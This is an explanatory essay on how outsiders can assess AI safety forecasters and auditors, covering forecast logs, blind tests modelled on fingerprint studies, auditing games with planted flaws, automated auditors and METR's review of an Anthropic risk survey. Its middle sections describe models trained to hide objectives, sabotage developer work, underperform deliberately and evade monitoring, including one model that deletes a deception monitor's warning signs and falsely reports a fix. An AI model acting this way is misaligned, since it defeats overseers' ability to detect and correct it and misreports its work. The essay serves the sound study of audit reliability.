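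A long record of fairly scored forecasts may still cover the wrong subject. A strategist who accurately predicts test results understands how fast AI is improving, but that skill may not extend to a neighbouring task such as judging whether a safeguard will hold, as Kahneman and Klein found in other professions. The tournament results also show no sign that people who are accurate about the near future agree more about the risk of extinction. Still, a strategist who persistently underestimates what models can do will probably underestimate the threats that depend on those abilities, so bad forecasts of progress are a reason to doubt a strategist's judgment even where good ones are only a weak reason to trust it.

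Waiting to see what happens barely helps to test forecasts of the gravest risks. Suppose one strategist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1, so reviewers will have to judge such estimates mainly on the reasons behind them.

### What an internal strategist would have to log

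A reviewer could score a company's strategist if the strategist logged forecasts from the start. Each log entry would need to contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and date | Will outside testers report a way round the new filter within 90 days of release? |
| How it resolves, and who decides | Yes if a named outside tester reproduces it in more than half of 100 attempts |
| Probability before discussion | 35%, entered on 3 March |
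| Later changes, with reasons | 50% on 20 March, after an internal test found a partial method |
| Baseline | 40%, because testers got round two of the last five filters in that time |
| Information available | Internal test results, but not the filter's training data |
| Condition | If the company releases the filter in its current form |
| Decision affected | Whether to delay release by a month |
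| Outcome | Yes, on 11 May |

The strategist should not be the only person who chooses the questions. Someone who scores a poor 0.30 on 20 hard questions can bring the average down to 0.039 by adding 180 easy ones at 0.01 each. An outside reviewer could write some of the questions and ask several employees to answer them separately. The log should also include questions the strategist declined to answer and entries nobody could resolve, since leaving them out can hide misses.

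Test scores should make up only part of the list, which could also include questions closer to safety, such as how many serious incidents the company will record next quarter, whether an outside team will overturn an internal finding, or how often staff will discover that a model has evaded its monitoring. The company would have to investigate these equally hard whatever the strategist had predicted, because it will record fewer incidents if it looks less hard for them.

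Much of this would be confidential. The company could give each entry to an outside body on the day the strategist makes it, or publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if the entry were altered. A fingerprint shows that an entry is unchanged, but not that the company has disclosed every entry, so the outside body would also need to count the entries. A strategist who answered six questions a week would reach 290 in a little under a year. Collecting 290 reasonably independent questions would take longer, and waiting for the slow ones to resolve would take longer still.

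## Testing auditors on cases with a known answer

A forecast log works for judging strategists because most of their questions eventually resolve. Auditors rarely learn whether a model they passed was sound, because people usually stop examining it once it has passed.

Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. A second team examines the model without knowing what the flaw is, or whether there is one, and the first team compares the verdict with what it planted. Repeating this with many models shows how often the auditors detect planted flaws.

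### What a blind test showed about fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners long worked without being tested on cases with a known answer. They compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person, and a court usually has no independent way to tell whether they are right. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recalls that people sometimes called the method "infallible", or claimed it had a "zero error rate", as long as an experienced examiner applied it properly. Mistakes in prominent cases cast doubt on these claims. After examiners misidentified a print in the 2004 Madrid bombing case, an FBI committee recommended testing examiners' performance.

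*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large test of fingerprint examiners. The researchers gave each of 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. They knew that 520 of the pairs in the pool came from the same finger and 224 did not. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike. Examiners could call a print unusable or a comparison inconclusive, as they can in ordinary work.

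In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, the examiners declared a false match six times, a rate of 0.1%. Wrong exclusions, in which an examiner declares that two prints from the same finger came from different people, were much more common, occurring in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85% made at least one wrong exclusion, though 65% had said they knew of none they had made since their training. Wrong exclusions, like wrong clean verdicts on AI models, seldom come to light.

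The test showed that examiners are not infallible, but false matches were rare even among prints that looked alike. More experienced examiners were not significantly more accurate. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology suggested using such tests to assess other forensic methods that depend on subjective judgement, according to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*.

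No two fingerprint examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working blind would probably have caught all six. Wrong exclusions tended to fall on the same misleading prints. Ulery and colleagues' figures imply that a second examiner would have repeated about one in six of them, compared with one in 19 if the examiners' mistakes had been unrelated. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) also retested examiners on prints they had already judged. The examiners repeated none of four false matches but 30% of their wrong exclusions. Some mistakes were momentary lapses, while others came from something in the print that misled the same person twice. In AI auditing, a test organiser could distinguish the two kinds of mistake by giving an auditor the same model again under another name.

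These error rates leave out cases in which examiners declined to answer. The average examiner matched only 32% of the pairs that came from the same finger, mostly because they judged the rest unusable or inconclusive. An AI auditor could likewise get a low error rate by answering "cannot tell" on difficult models. Test results should therefore include how often each auditor gave no verdict.

### Auditing games

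AI safety researchers call such tests auditing games. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Some of the evidence came from a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. In another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

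In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. They told a copy of it to sabotage work for Anthropic, gave it tasks like those Anthropic's staff set, and collected the responses. Then they deleted the instructions and the copy's private reasoning, and trained a new model on what remained. The new model sabotaged Anthropic's work without being told to.

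The researchers made three saboteur models in this way. They trained two on responses to instructions asking for subtle damage, and the third on responses to instructions asking for as much damage as possible. They also trained one of the first two on invented documents about a Claude that turns against Anthropic over the company's misconduct. They then added two models with no sabotage training.

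Petri, a program that tests a model by holding conversations with it, then produced about 2,100 transcripts and scored them for worrying behaviour. In one, a model was asked to repair a crashing program that watched other AI systems for signs of deception. The model deleted the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the fault. Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's authors, had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

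Petri's overall summary and average scores exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it didn't show up in the averages because even the models without sabotage training misbehaved in scattered ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The success depended on both Petri and Bowman's reading, so it is weak evidence of how well Petri would work alone or with a less careful reader.

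The saboteurs had also not learned to hide. Treutlein and colleagues think it would be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or one that behaved well whenever it detected an audit. The game shows that Anthropic's audit can catch a fairly open saboteur. The company had previously assumed this without testing it.

### Automated auditors

Auditing games with human players are slow, and people cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Automated auditors can take the same test repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts. One of the agents described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

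Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour each time. The researchers counted an examination as a success if any guess was right.

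| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model under test to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes many prompts that lead the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

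Some tools made the agent perform worse. Trying to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. When it had Petri's transcripts, it relied on them too much and asked fewer questions of its own. If an auditor is said to have access to a model's internal workings, a reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that this access improves the auditor's results.

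The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Results also differed greatly between behaviours. With conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

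Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and later auditors have reported higher scores. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), a team of independent researchers said that an auditor with their tool found 73% of AuditBench's planted behaviours on average. The tool looks for text that the altered model is much more likely to produce than a trusted model is, which sometimes repeats the altered model's training material word for word. The team pointed out that a model that had developed a hidden aim by itself would have no such training material to repeat.

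The definition of success also affects these scores. Someone who knew AuditBench's 14 behaviours and always named the same ten would score 71% without examining any model. The agent did not have the list, but it is now public, so future auditors may know it. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a stricter rule for another set of models. The auditor's final report had to name the specific bias, such as a preference for owls, and a report that only said the model seemed biased counted as a failure. A company may still want to hear that suspicion because it could justify further investigation, but a test should count it separately.

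### How many test models are enough

Three successes in four attempts give an estimated detection rate of 75%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 99%. An auditor whose true rate was only 19% would still succeed at least three times in four about 2.5% of the time. Seven successes in ten would narrow the interval to about 35% to 93%. In the 2025 game, all four teams also examined the same model, so the result provides some evidence about how teams differ in finding one particular flaw, but almost no evidence about how many other flaws any of them would find.

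A company might want 95% confidence that an auditor catches at least 90% of flaws. An auditor who catches exactly 90% has this chance of finding 29 in a row:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

An auditor who catches only 90% of flaws has just under a 5% chance of finding all the flaws in a test of 29 flawed models, and just over a 5% chance with 28. A test that allows no misses therefore needs 29 models to rule out such an auditor at the 5% level. A test that allows one miss needs 46, and one that allows two needs 61. An auditor who catches 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so a company should not treat a single miss as proof of incompetence.

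The test must also include sound models. Otherwise, an auditor who called every model flawed would get a perfect score. Auditors who know that every model has a flaw also have a reason to keep searching that they lack in ordinary work. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. The organisers should also keep the number of flawed models secret, because knowing it makes guessing easier. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, someone who tossed a coin for each model would label all five correctly one time in 32. Someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs could do so one time in ten by guessing.

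Bowman's perfect result still leaves both of his error rates very uncertain. At 95% confidence, catching all three sabotaging models shows only that his detection rate for models like these is at least 37%, and clearing both sound models shows only that his false-alarm rate is at most 78%. To show a false-alarm rate below 5% with the same confidence, an auditor would have to clear 59 sound models without an error.

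A test with 29 flawed models and 59 sound ones would take about 35 hours at Bowman's pace, once Petri had produced the transcripts. Inventing the flaws may be harder than examining the models. AuditBench has only 14 different behaviours, and finding the same one in four versions of a model is weaker evidence than finding four different ones. The 16 repeated attempts on each model show how consistent the agent is, but add little evidence about how it would perform on a new kind of flaw.

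The two error rates also have to come from the same test. An auditor can catch more flaws by reporting weaker suspicions, but this also produces more false alarms. An auditor who detects 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound models might detect 80% this way, but wrongly flag 25% of sound models. A company that heard only about the higher detection rate would think the auditor had become more skilled.

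False alarms are hard to count because nobody can be sure that a model without a planted flaw has no other flaws. One of the supposedly harmless models in Anthropic's game gave a clearly false report while monitoring another system. If an auditor had flagged it for this, the flag would have counted as a false alarm under the answer key, even though the fault was real. The organisers need to investigate such alarms before scoring them, ideally without knowing which auditor raised them.

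### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The most serious objection to these tests is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that narrow training tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely. Arcadia Alignment found that some AuditBench models reproduced their training material. The training documents had described a fictional AI called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus, and at least one of these names appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. If the sample was typical, about 3% of all responses revealed the hidden behaviour unprompted, and an auditor who read 100 responses would very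 probably see one that did.

One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results came from models built on Llama rather than Qwen. He said an unusual training format probably explained the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had found in the Qwen models. Another reader thought the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were more noticeable than they should be in a hard test of auditing.

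Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily it is found. ("Model organism" is the researchers' term for a model with a planted behaviour.) They gave small models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activity still found the habits much more easily in some models than in others. The habit was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a normal stage of training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was usually harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

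Planting a flaw can also make an audit harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined an earlier collection of models that had learned secret rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. In ordinary conversation, these models scored only about 86% as high as the original model. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models kept more of their abilities. One tool for reading internal activity recovered the rule better from the models whose abilities improved most. The researchers recommend checking that a test model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its other abilities and otherwise writes and reasons like the original.

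A test score could therefore be too high because the planted flaws are too easy to find, or too low because the models are damaged. A reviewer can't correct for this without knowing how the organisers planted the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models made in many different ways, because nobody knows which will best resemble future models. The score on the hardest group of models is more useful to a cautious reviewer than the average. A failure on an undamaged model with an obvious flaw is especially informative, because an auditor who misses open sabotage has little chance of catching it when it is hidden.

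Researchers can also test auditing methods on natural flaws that someone else has already found. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. An earlier automated search had found prompts that triggered this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. The new method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share of its adjustable settings change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily. When only 5% of the settings could change, the Qwen model showed 64% as much false reporting as it did after unrestricted training, but none of the anger or drug recommendations.

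This result matches that of the earlier search, so it is some evidence that the method works on a flaw nobody planted. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour before using the method, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Known natural flaws are also an incomplete test set, because they are probably easier to find than undiscovered ones.

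### From the test to the next audit

People who know they are taking a test may work harder than usual or apply a different standard. The fingerprint examiners knew they were being tested, although the researchers told them to take the same care as in casework. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that researchers have limited information about how much evidence forensic examiners require in real cases. AI auditors may also raise an alarm more readily when they expect planted flaws and the alarm will not delay a product.

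Ulery and colleagues would have preferred to test examiners without their knowledge, but thought this might be impossible where examiners handle physical evidence. AI auditors work entirely with electronic material, so a company could slip a model with a planted flaw into their ordinary queue. The auditors would have to agree in advance that this might happen at any time. Someone outside the audit team would keep the answer and reveal it before an alarm disrupted a real release. A company that audits only a few models a year could not collect 29 results this way, but even two or three hidden tests could show whether auditors do much worse when they don't expect a test.

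A group's score may also describe few of its members. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. About 80% made no errors on bullets, and a few examiners made most of the mistakes. The fingerprint test could not measure individual false-positive rates well, because each person saw only about 33 pairs from different fingers. Someone who made no false matches in 33 attempts could still have a true false-positive rate of 9%. To judge one auditor, a company has to test that person alone on enough models, as well as test the whole team with its usual tools.

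The same auditor may do better or worse with different information. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the results of automated audits can depend on what the auditor receives, such as a copy of the code the model will work on. If auditors had a month and full access in the test but get a week and only chat access in the real audit, their test score will probably overstate how well they do in the real audit.

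An auditor's old score can become obsolete when a new model is better at noticing an audit or has a kind of flaw that the test did not include. Before each important audit, the company could plant flaws in a few copies of the new model and mix them with unaltered copies, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This would test the auditors on a model with nearly the same abilities as the one they must judge. It still would not show how often they detect flaws that nobody has imagined, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of.

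## Disclosed reasoning

An auditor with a good test score can still be wrong about a particular model, and many auditors have no score. A reviewer can also ask for the auditor's reasons, which may show that the auditor examined the right version for long enough, or that the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

### What reasons add to a verdict

Suppose an auditor reports only that the chance of a serious flaw is 3%. A reviewer can accept, discount or ignore the figure, depending on what they know about the auditor. Now suppose the auditor explains the figure. She started from 20%, because one in five earlier models had such a flaw, and ran three independent tests. A sound model was twice as likely as a flawed one to pass each test, and this model passed all three. The odds of a flaw therefore fell from 1:4 to 1:32, a chance of about 3%.

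If the reviewer finds that she ran one of the tests on an older version of the model, they can remove that test from the calculation. The odds go back up to 1:16, or a 5.9% chance. A company that releases models only when the chance of a flaw is below 5% would have to reconsider. The reviewer could not have made this correction from the 3% figure alone.

When researchers disclose their reasoning, several people can also divide the work of checking it. A statistician can check the arithmetic while a security specialist examines the sealed environment where the tests ran, and neither has to know much about hidden aims. The reviewer has to defer only on the parts that nobody could check.

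### Claims a reviewer can and cannot check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the listener cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and the listener may be able to check it, either at once or later. Some esoteric statements use words the listener doesn't know. Others, such as "This model would not sabotage its developers' work," are easy to understand, but the listener still cannot assess them.

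Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a layperson is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion or what other specialists would say against them. Goldman therefore distinguishes two ways an argument can give someone a reason to believe its conclusion. In the direct way, the listener has good reason to accept the premises, sees that they support the conclusion and accepts it on that basis. In the indirect way, the listener infers from how the expert argues that this expert knows more than the rival and is therefore probably right.

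The indirect way takes two inferences, from a person's performance to their expertise and from their expertise to the truth of their claims, and either can fail. Winning a debate is some evidence of expertise, but a polished speaker can seem expert without being one. In a footnote Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for a convincing one. This warning applies to companies, which have the money to hire convincing speakers.

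Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the listener. "The auditors removed the model's safety training before they measured its abilities" means little to most people, but a machine-learning researcher with the files could confirm it in an afternoon. Even a highly technical report contains statements that almost anyone with the right documents could check, such as how many people answered a question or which version of the model they had used.

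Checking these statements gives indirect evidence about the rest. An auditor who misreports the number of tests has probably been careless elsewhere. Getting such details right is weaker evidence in the auditor's favour, because people take more care over claims they know others can check.

### When only the expert's word joins the evidence to the conclusion

American judges often hear experts whose evidence seems to fall short of their conclusions. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid inside the city's transformers. In 1983 the city discovered that PCBs, a group of hazardous chemicals, had contaminated some of the fluid. Joiner learned in 1991 that he had lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years and both his parents had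 smoked, but he sued the manufacturers, claiming that PCBs had promoted the disease. His experts testified that his exposure had probably contributed to his cancer.

The trial judge looked at the studies behind this opinion. In some of them, researchers had injected massive doses of PCBs into infant mice, which developed a different cancer from Joiner's. No study had shown the same effect in adult mice, and one of his experts admitted that none had shown it in any other species. Four more studies followed groups of people:

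- At an Italian factory, more former workers than expected had died of lung cancer, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking the deaths to their exposure there.
- At a Monsanto factory that made PCBs, the increase in lung cancer deaths was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not suggest a link.
- At a Norwegian cable company, the increase was significant, but the study concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.
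- In Japan, the increase was also significant, but the people had swallowed toxic rice oil and met other possible causes of cancer as well.

The judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Joiner had argued that courts should examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. The Court answered that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct. Experts often extrapolate from data, but no rule requires a court to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", or unsupported assertion. A judge may decide that there is "simply too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

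A judge without training in toxicology could assess the experts' reasoning because so much of what mattered could be understood without that training. Anyone who reads the Norwegian study can see that it does not mention PCBs. The judge also gave Joiner's side a chance to explain how its experts had reasoned from infant mice to a grown man. It argued instead about whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion, which was not the question. A reviewer might similarly ask an AI auditor how hour-long tests can show that a model would not sabotage a month-long project. An auditor who replies by defending the use of tests in general has not answered the question.

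The decision concerns what a jury may hear and leaves open whether PCBs harmed Joiner. The Supreme Court held only that the judge had discretion to exclude the testimony, without saying whether it would have done the same. Similarly, a gap in an auditor's reasoning shows that the stated evidence does not establish the conclusion, but the model may still be safe. Any further trust has to be based on something else, such as the auditor's results on models with known flaws.

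A reviewer can also apply the principle unfairly to an expert by dismissing each piece of evidence separately, because several weak studies with different faults can together make a strong case. The Court allowed for this when it held that the judge could find Joiner's studies insufficient "individually or in combination".

### What useful disclosure contains

An expert can publish a great deal without showing readers why they should believe the conclusions. Muehlhauser (2017) explains how to avoid this in *Reasoning Transparency*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he then worked. He starts from readers' need to know how far an analysis should change their minds. Similarly, people who write safety cases state a main claim about a particular use of a system, divide it into smaller claims and attach the evidence for each, so that readers can see which claims would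 fail if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

A useful disclosure by an AI auditor would contain at least five things.

- **The main claim.** It should come first and say which model and which use it covers.
- **A probability.** Words such as "plausible" mean different things to different readers. Muehlhauser once gave a 70% range of 10 to 120 years for the arrival of human-level AI, and added that the estimate was unstable.
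- **The evidence that carries most weight.** He praises his own report on insomnia for making it clear that his conclusions came almost entirely from randomised trials, and criticises his report on carbohydrates and obesity for failing to do so.
- **What the author did not check.** He wrote of one measure of sleep that "supposedly (I haven't checked)" it agreed with a better one. In another report he disclosed that he had spent less than an hour on a review.
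- **What would change the author's mind.** An auditor might say that a single transcript of deliberate concealment would be enough, or that no test result would, because the judgement depends on how the company trained the model.

Muehlhauser also asks authors to say what kind of support they have for each claim, including whether they read a study carefully or skimmed it, and whether they can assess an expert's opinion or have to accept it on trust. A risk report that did this would let outsiders see where the company's specialists were deferring to someone else.

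Disclosing reasoning in detail takes time. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation had 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts should not go so far. Open Philanthropy decided that explaining nearly everything was a suitable goal for GiveWell, which exists to make recommendations to the public, but not for Open Philanthropy. An AI company that asks the public to accept its judgement of a catastrophic risk is closer to GiveWell's position than to Open Philanthropy's.

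A stated probability gives the reader a clear claim that others can later score or dispute. Stating it doesn't make it accurate, as Muehlhauser says of his own probabilities.

### A survey of 16 employees

A review published by the evaluator METR in May 2026 shows how much can depend on such details. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger that AI might automate scientific research. Anthropic feared that this could speed up progress enough to upset the global balance of power, or give AI systems with dangerous aims the means to do great harm. It rated the current risk "very low" because its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "not at (or very close to)" being able to fully automate research in key fields. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for the other fields.

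Anthropic's tests could no longer establish this on their own. On one internal set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the highest useful score on most of them. On another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that it could rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher only if the score was below 0.6. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but said that it had "low confidence" in this.

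The argument therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 put the probability above 50%, which was the threshold.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material in March. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected first to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

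The wording also favoured a negative answer. The title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards under Anthropic's policy, and employees read in the opening that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor fault but thought it might lead people to understate what the model could do.

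Five of the 16 first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misjudged which threshold was meant, thinking of a different or easier one, or become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

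If the company contacts people on only one side, it can bias the total even when each conversation is fair. Suppose four of the 16 misread the question. Two thought the threshold was likely but chose "unlikely", and two made the opposite mistake. Contacting only those whose answers implied a high risk would correct the second pair's answers but not the first pair's. The survey would then understate the staff's concern, even though every correction was right.

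One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate. It would have reported that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15, after the follow-up, thought the chance was below 50%.

### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

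METR also questioned the steps from the survey to the rating. Anthropic had offered no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see the case for it. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate AI research without fully automating it, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

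A careful reader could have found that second gap in the published report. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry cover models that can fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The report concluded that its models were below this threshold, but most of its evidence concerned full automation.

METR rated the main claims separately in its updated review. A significant issue is one that creates meaningful doubt about a claim without overturning the report's key conclusion.

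| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

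Much of that second kind of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. The company's judgement was probably right, but it had not shown this at the time. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes would count the judgement as a success for the people who made it. The reasoning Anthropic disclosed gives much less ground for trusting them on the next model, where a similar survey might miss a real danger.

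METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the report. One would clarify that a respondent had never directly answered the question. The other would describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR published one review of the original text and another of the text with the expected corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. Both corrections would make the report more accurate, but neither would change "below 50%" to "very unlikely".

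Most of the survey's defects would have stayed hidden without the material that Anthropic shared.

| Fact about the survey | Who could see it before METR's review |
|---|---|
| 16 people took part, and the threshold was a chance above 50% | Any reader of the risk report |
| Five people first answered differently, and Anthropic contacted them | Any reader of the system card, a separate technical document on the model |
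| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | People with access to the questions |
| The title and headings pointed towards a negative result | People with access to the questions |
| One person never directly answered | People who knew what the follow-up had found |

Readers can assess all of these facts without expertise in AI. Judging whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher takes specialist knowledge, but a pollster who had never trained a model could have found most of the survey's flaws.

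The private material also helped Anthropic's case. METR said that examples of the model's mistakes, together with further details about its use and abilities, added meaningful evidence that the risk was low, though still not enough without outside evidence. A company that publishes only a summary may be withholding evidence that supports its conclusion as well as evidence that weakens it.

Anthropic later became less sure of its answer. In August 2026 it rated the risk from automated research as "low", according to Webull, and reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. By then the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, which is closer to METR's question about acceleration. Anthropic still judged its models to be below the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quoted it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

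### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

METR had another reason to doubt the survey, which better wording would not have removed. Its own experiment had found that skilled people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks and recorded how long each took.

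Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Outside specialists also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The programmers had logged the times that contradicted them. They could record how long a task took, but they had not done the same task the other way. Anthropic asked survey respondents what a model might do after three months of improvements to its tools, which is even harder to observe. METR was especially sceptical about such answers from people who had spent little time with the model.

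This doesn't show which way Anthropic's employees would err. If they overestimated Opus 4.6, as the programmers had overestimated AI, their negative answers would be more convincing. But judging whether a tool saves time is a different task from judging whether it could replace a colleague, so they might have underestimated the model instead. The experiment is better evidence against the employees' estimates, in the same survey, of how much the model had increased their productivity. Those estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

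METR's later data make the slowdown itself a poor guide to newer AI. The first experiment used tools from early 2025, and its 95% range was from 2% to 39% longer. METR began another experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that programmers who had taken part before finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits in an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

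Both ranges include no effect, and METR thought the true speed-up could be much higher among the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a programmer from the first experiment says he held back large, open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

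The first experiment still shows that people's impressions can differ greatly from their own records, because both concerned the same period and tools. Part of the difference might have come from the tasks people held back, if they had these in mind when they estimated the benefit. METR later ran its own survey about AI's effect on work, and called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise hard to study (METR, 2026). Anthropic's mistake was to base most of its argument on a survey.

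### When having to explain distorts the work

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that asking experts for their reasons can make their work worse. His paper *Transparency Is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that demands for transparency lead people to hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen adds that experts often act on reasons that only someone with similar training or experience can appreciate. If they must justify every decision to outsiders, they will be under pressure to make only decisions that outsiders can follow, which leaves some of their skill unused. He accepts that transparency exposes corruption, but thinks it also deprives the public of some of what it needs experts for.

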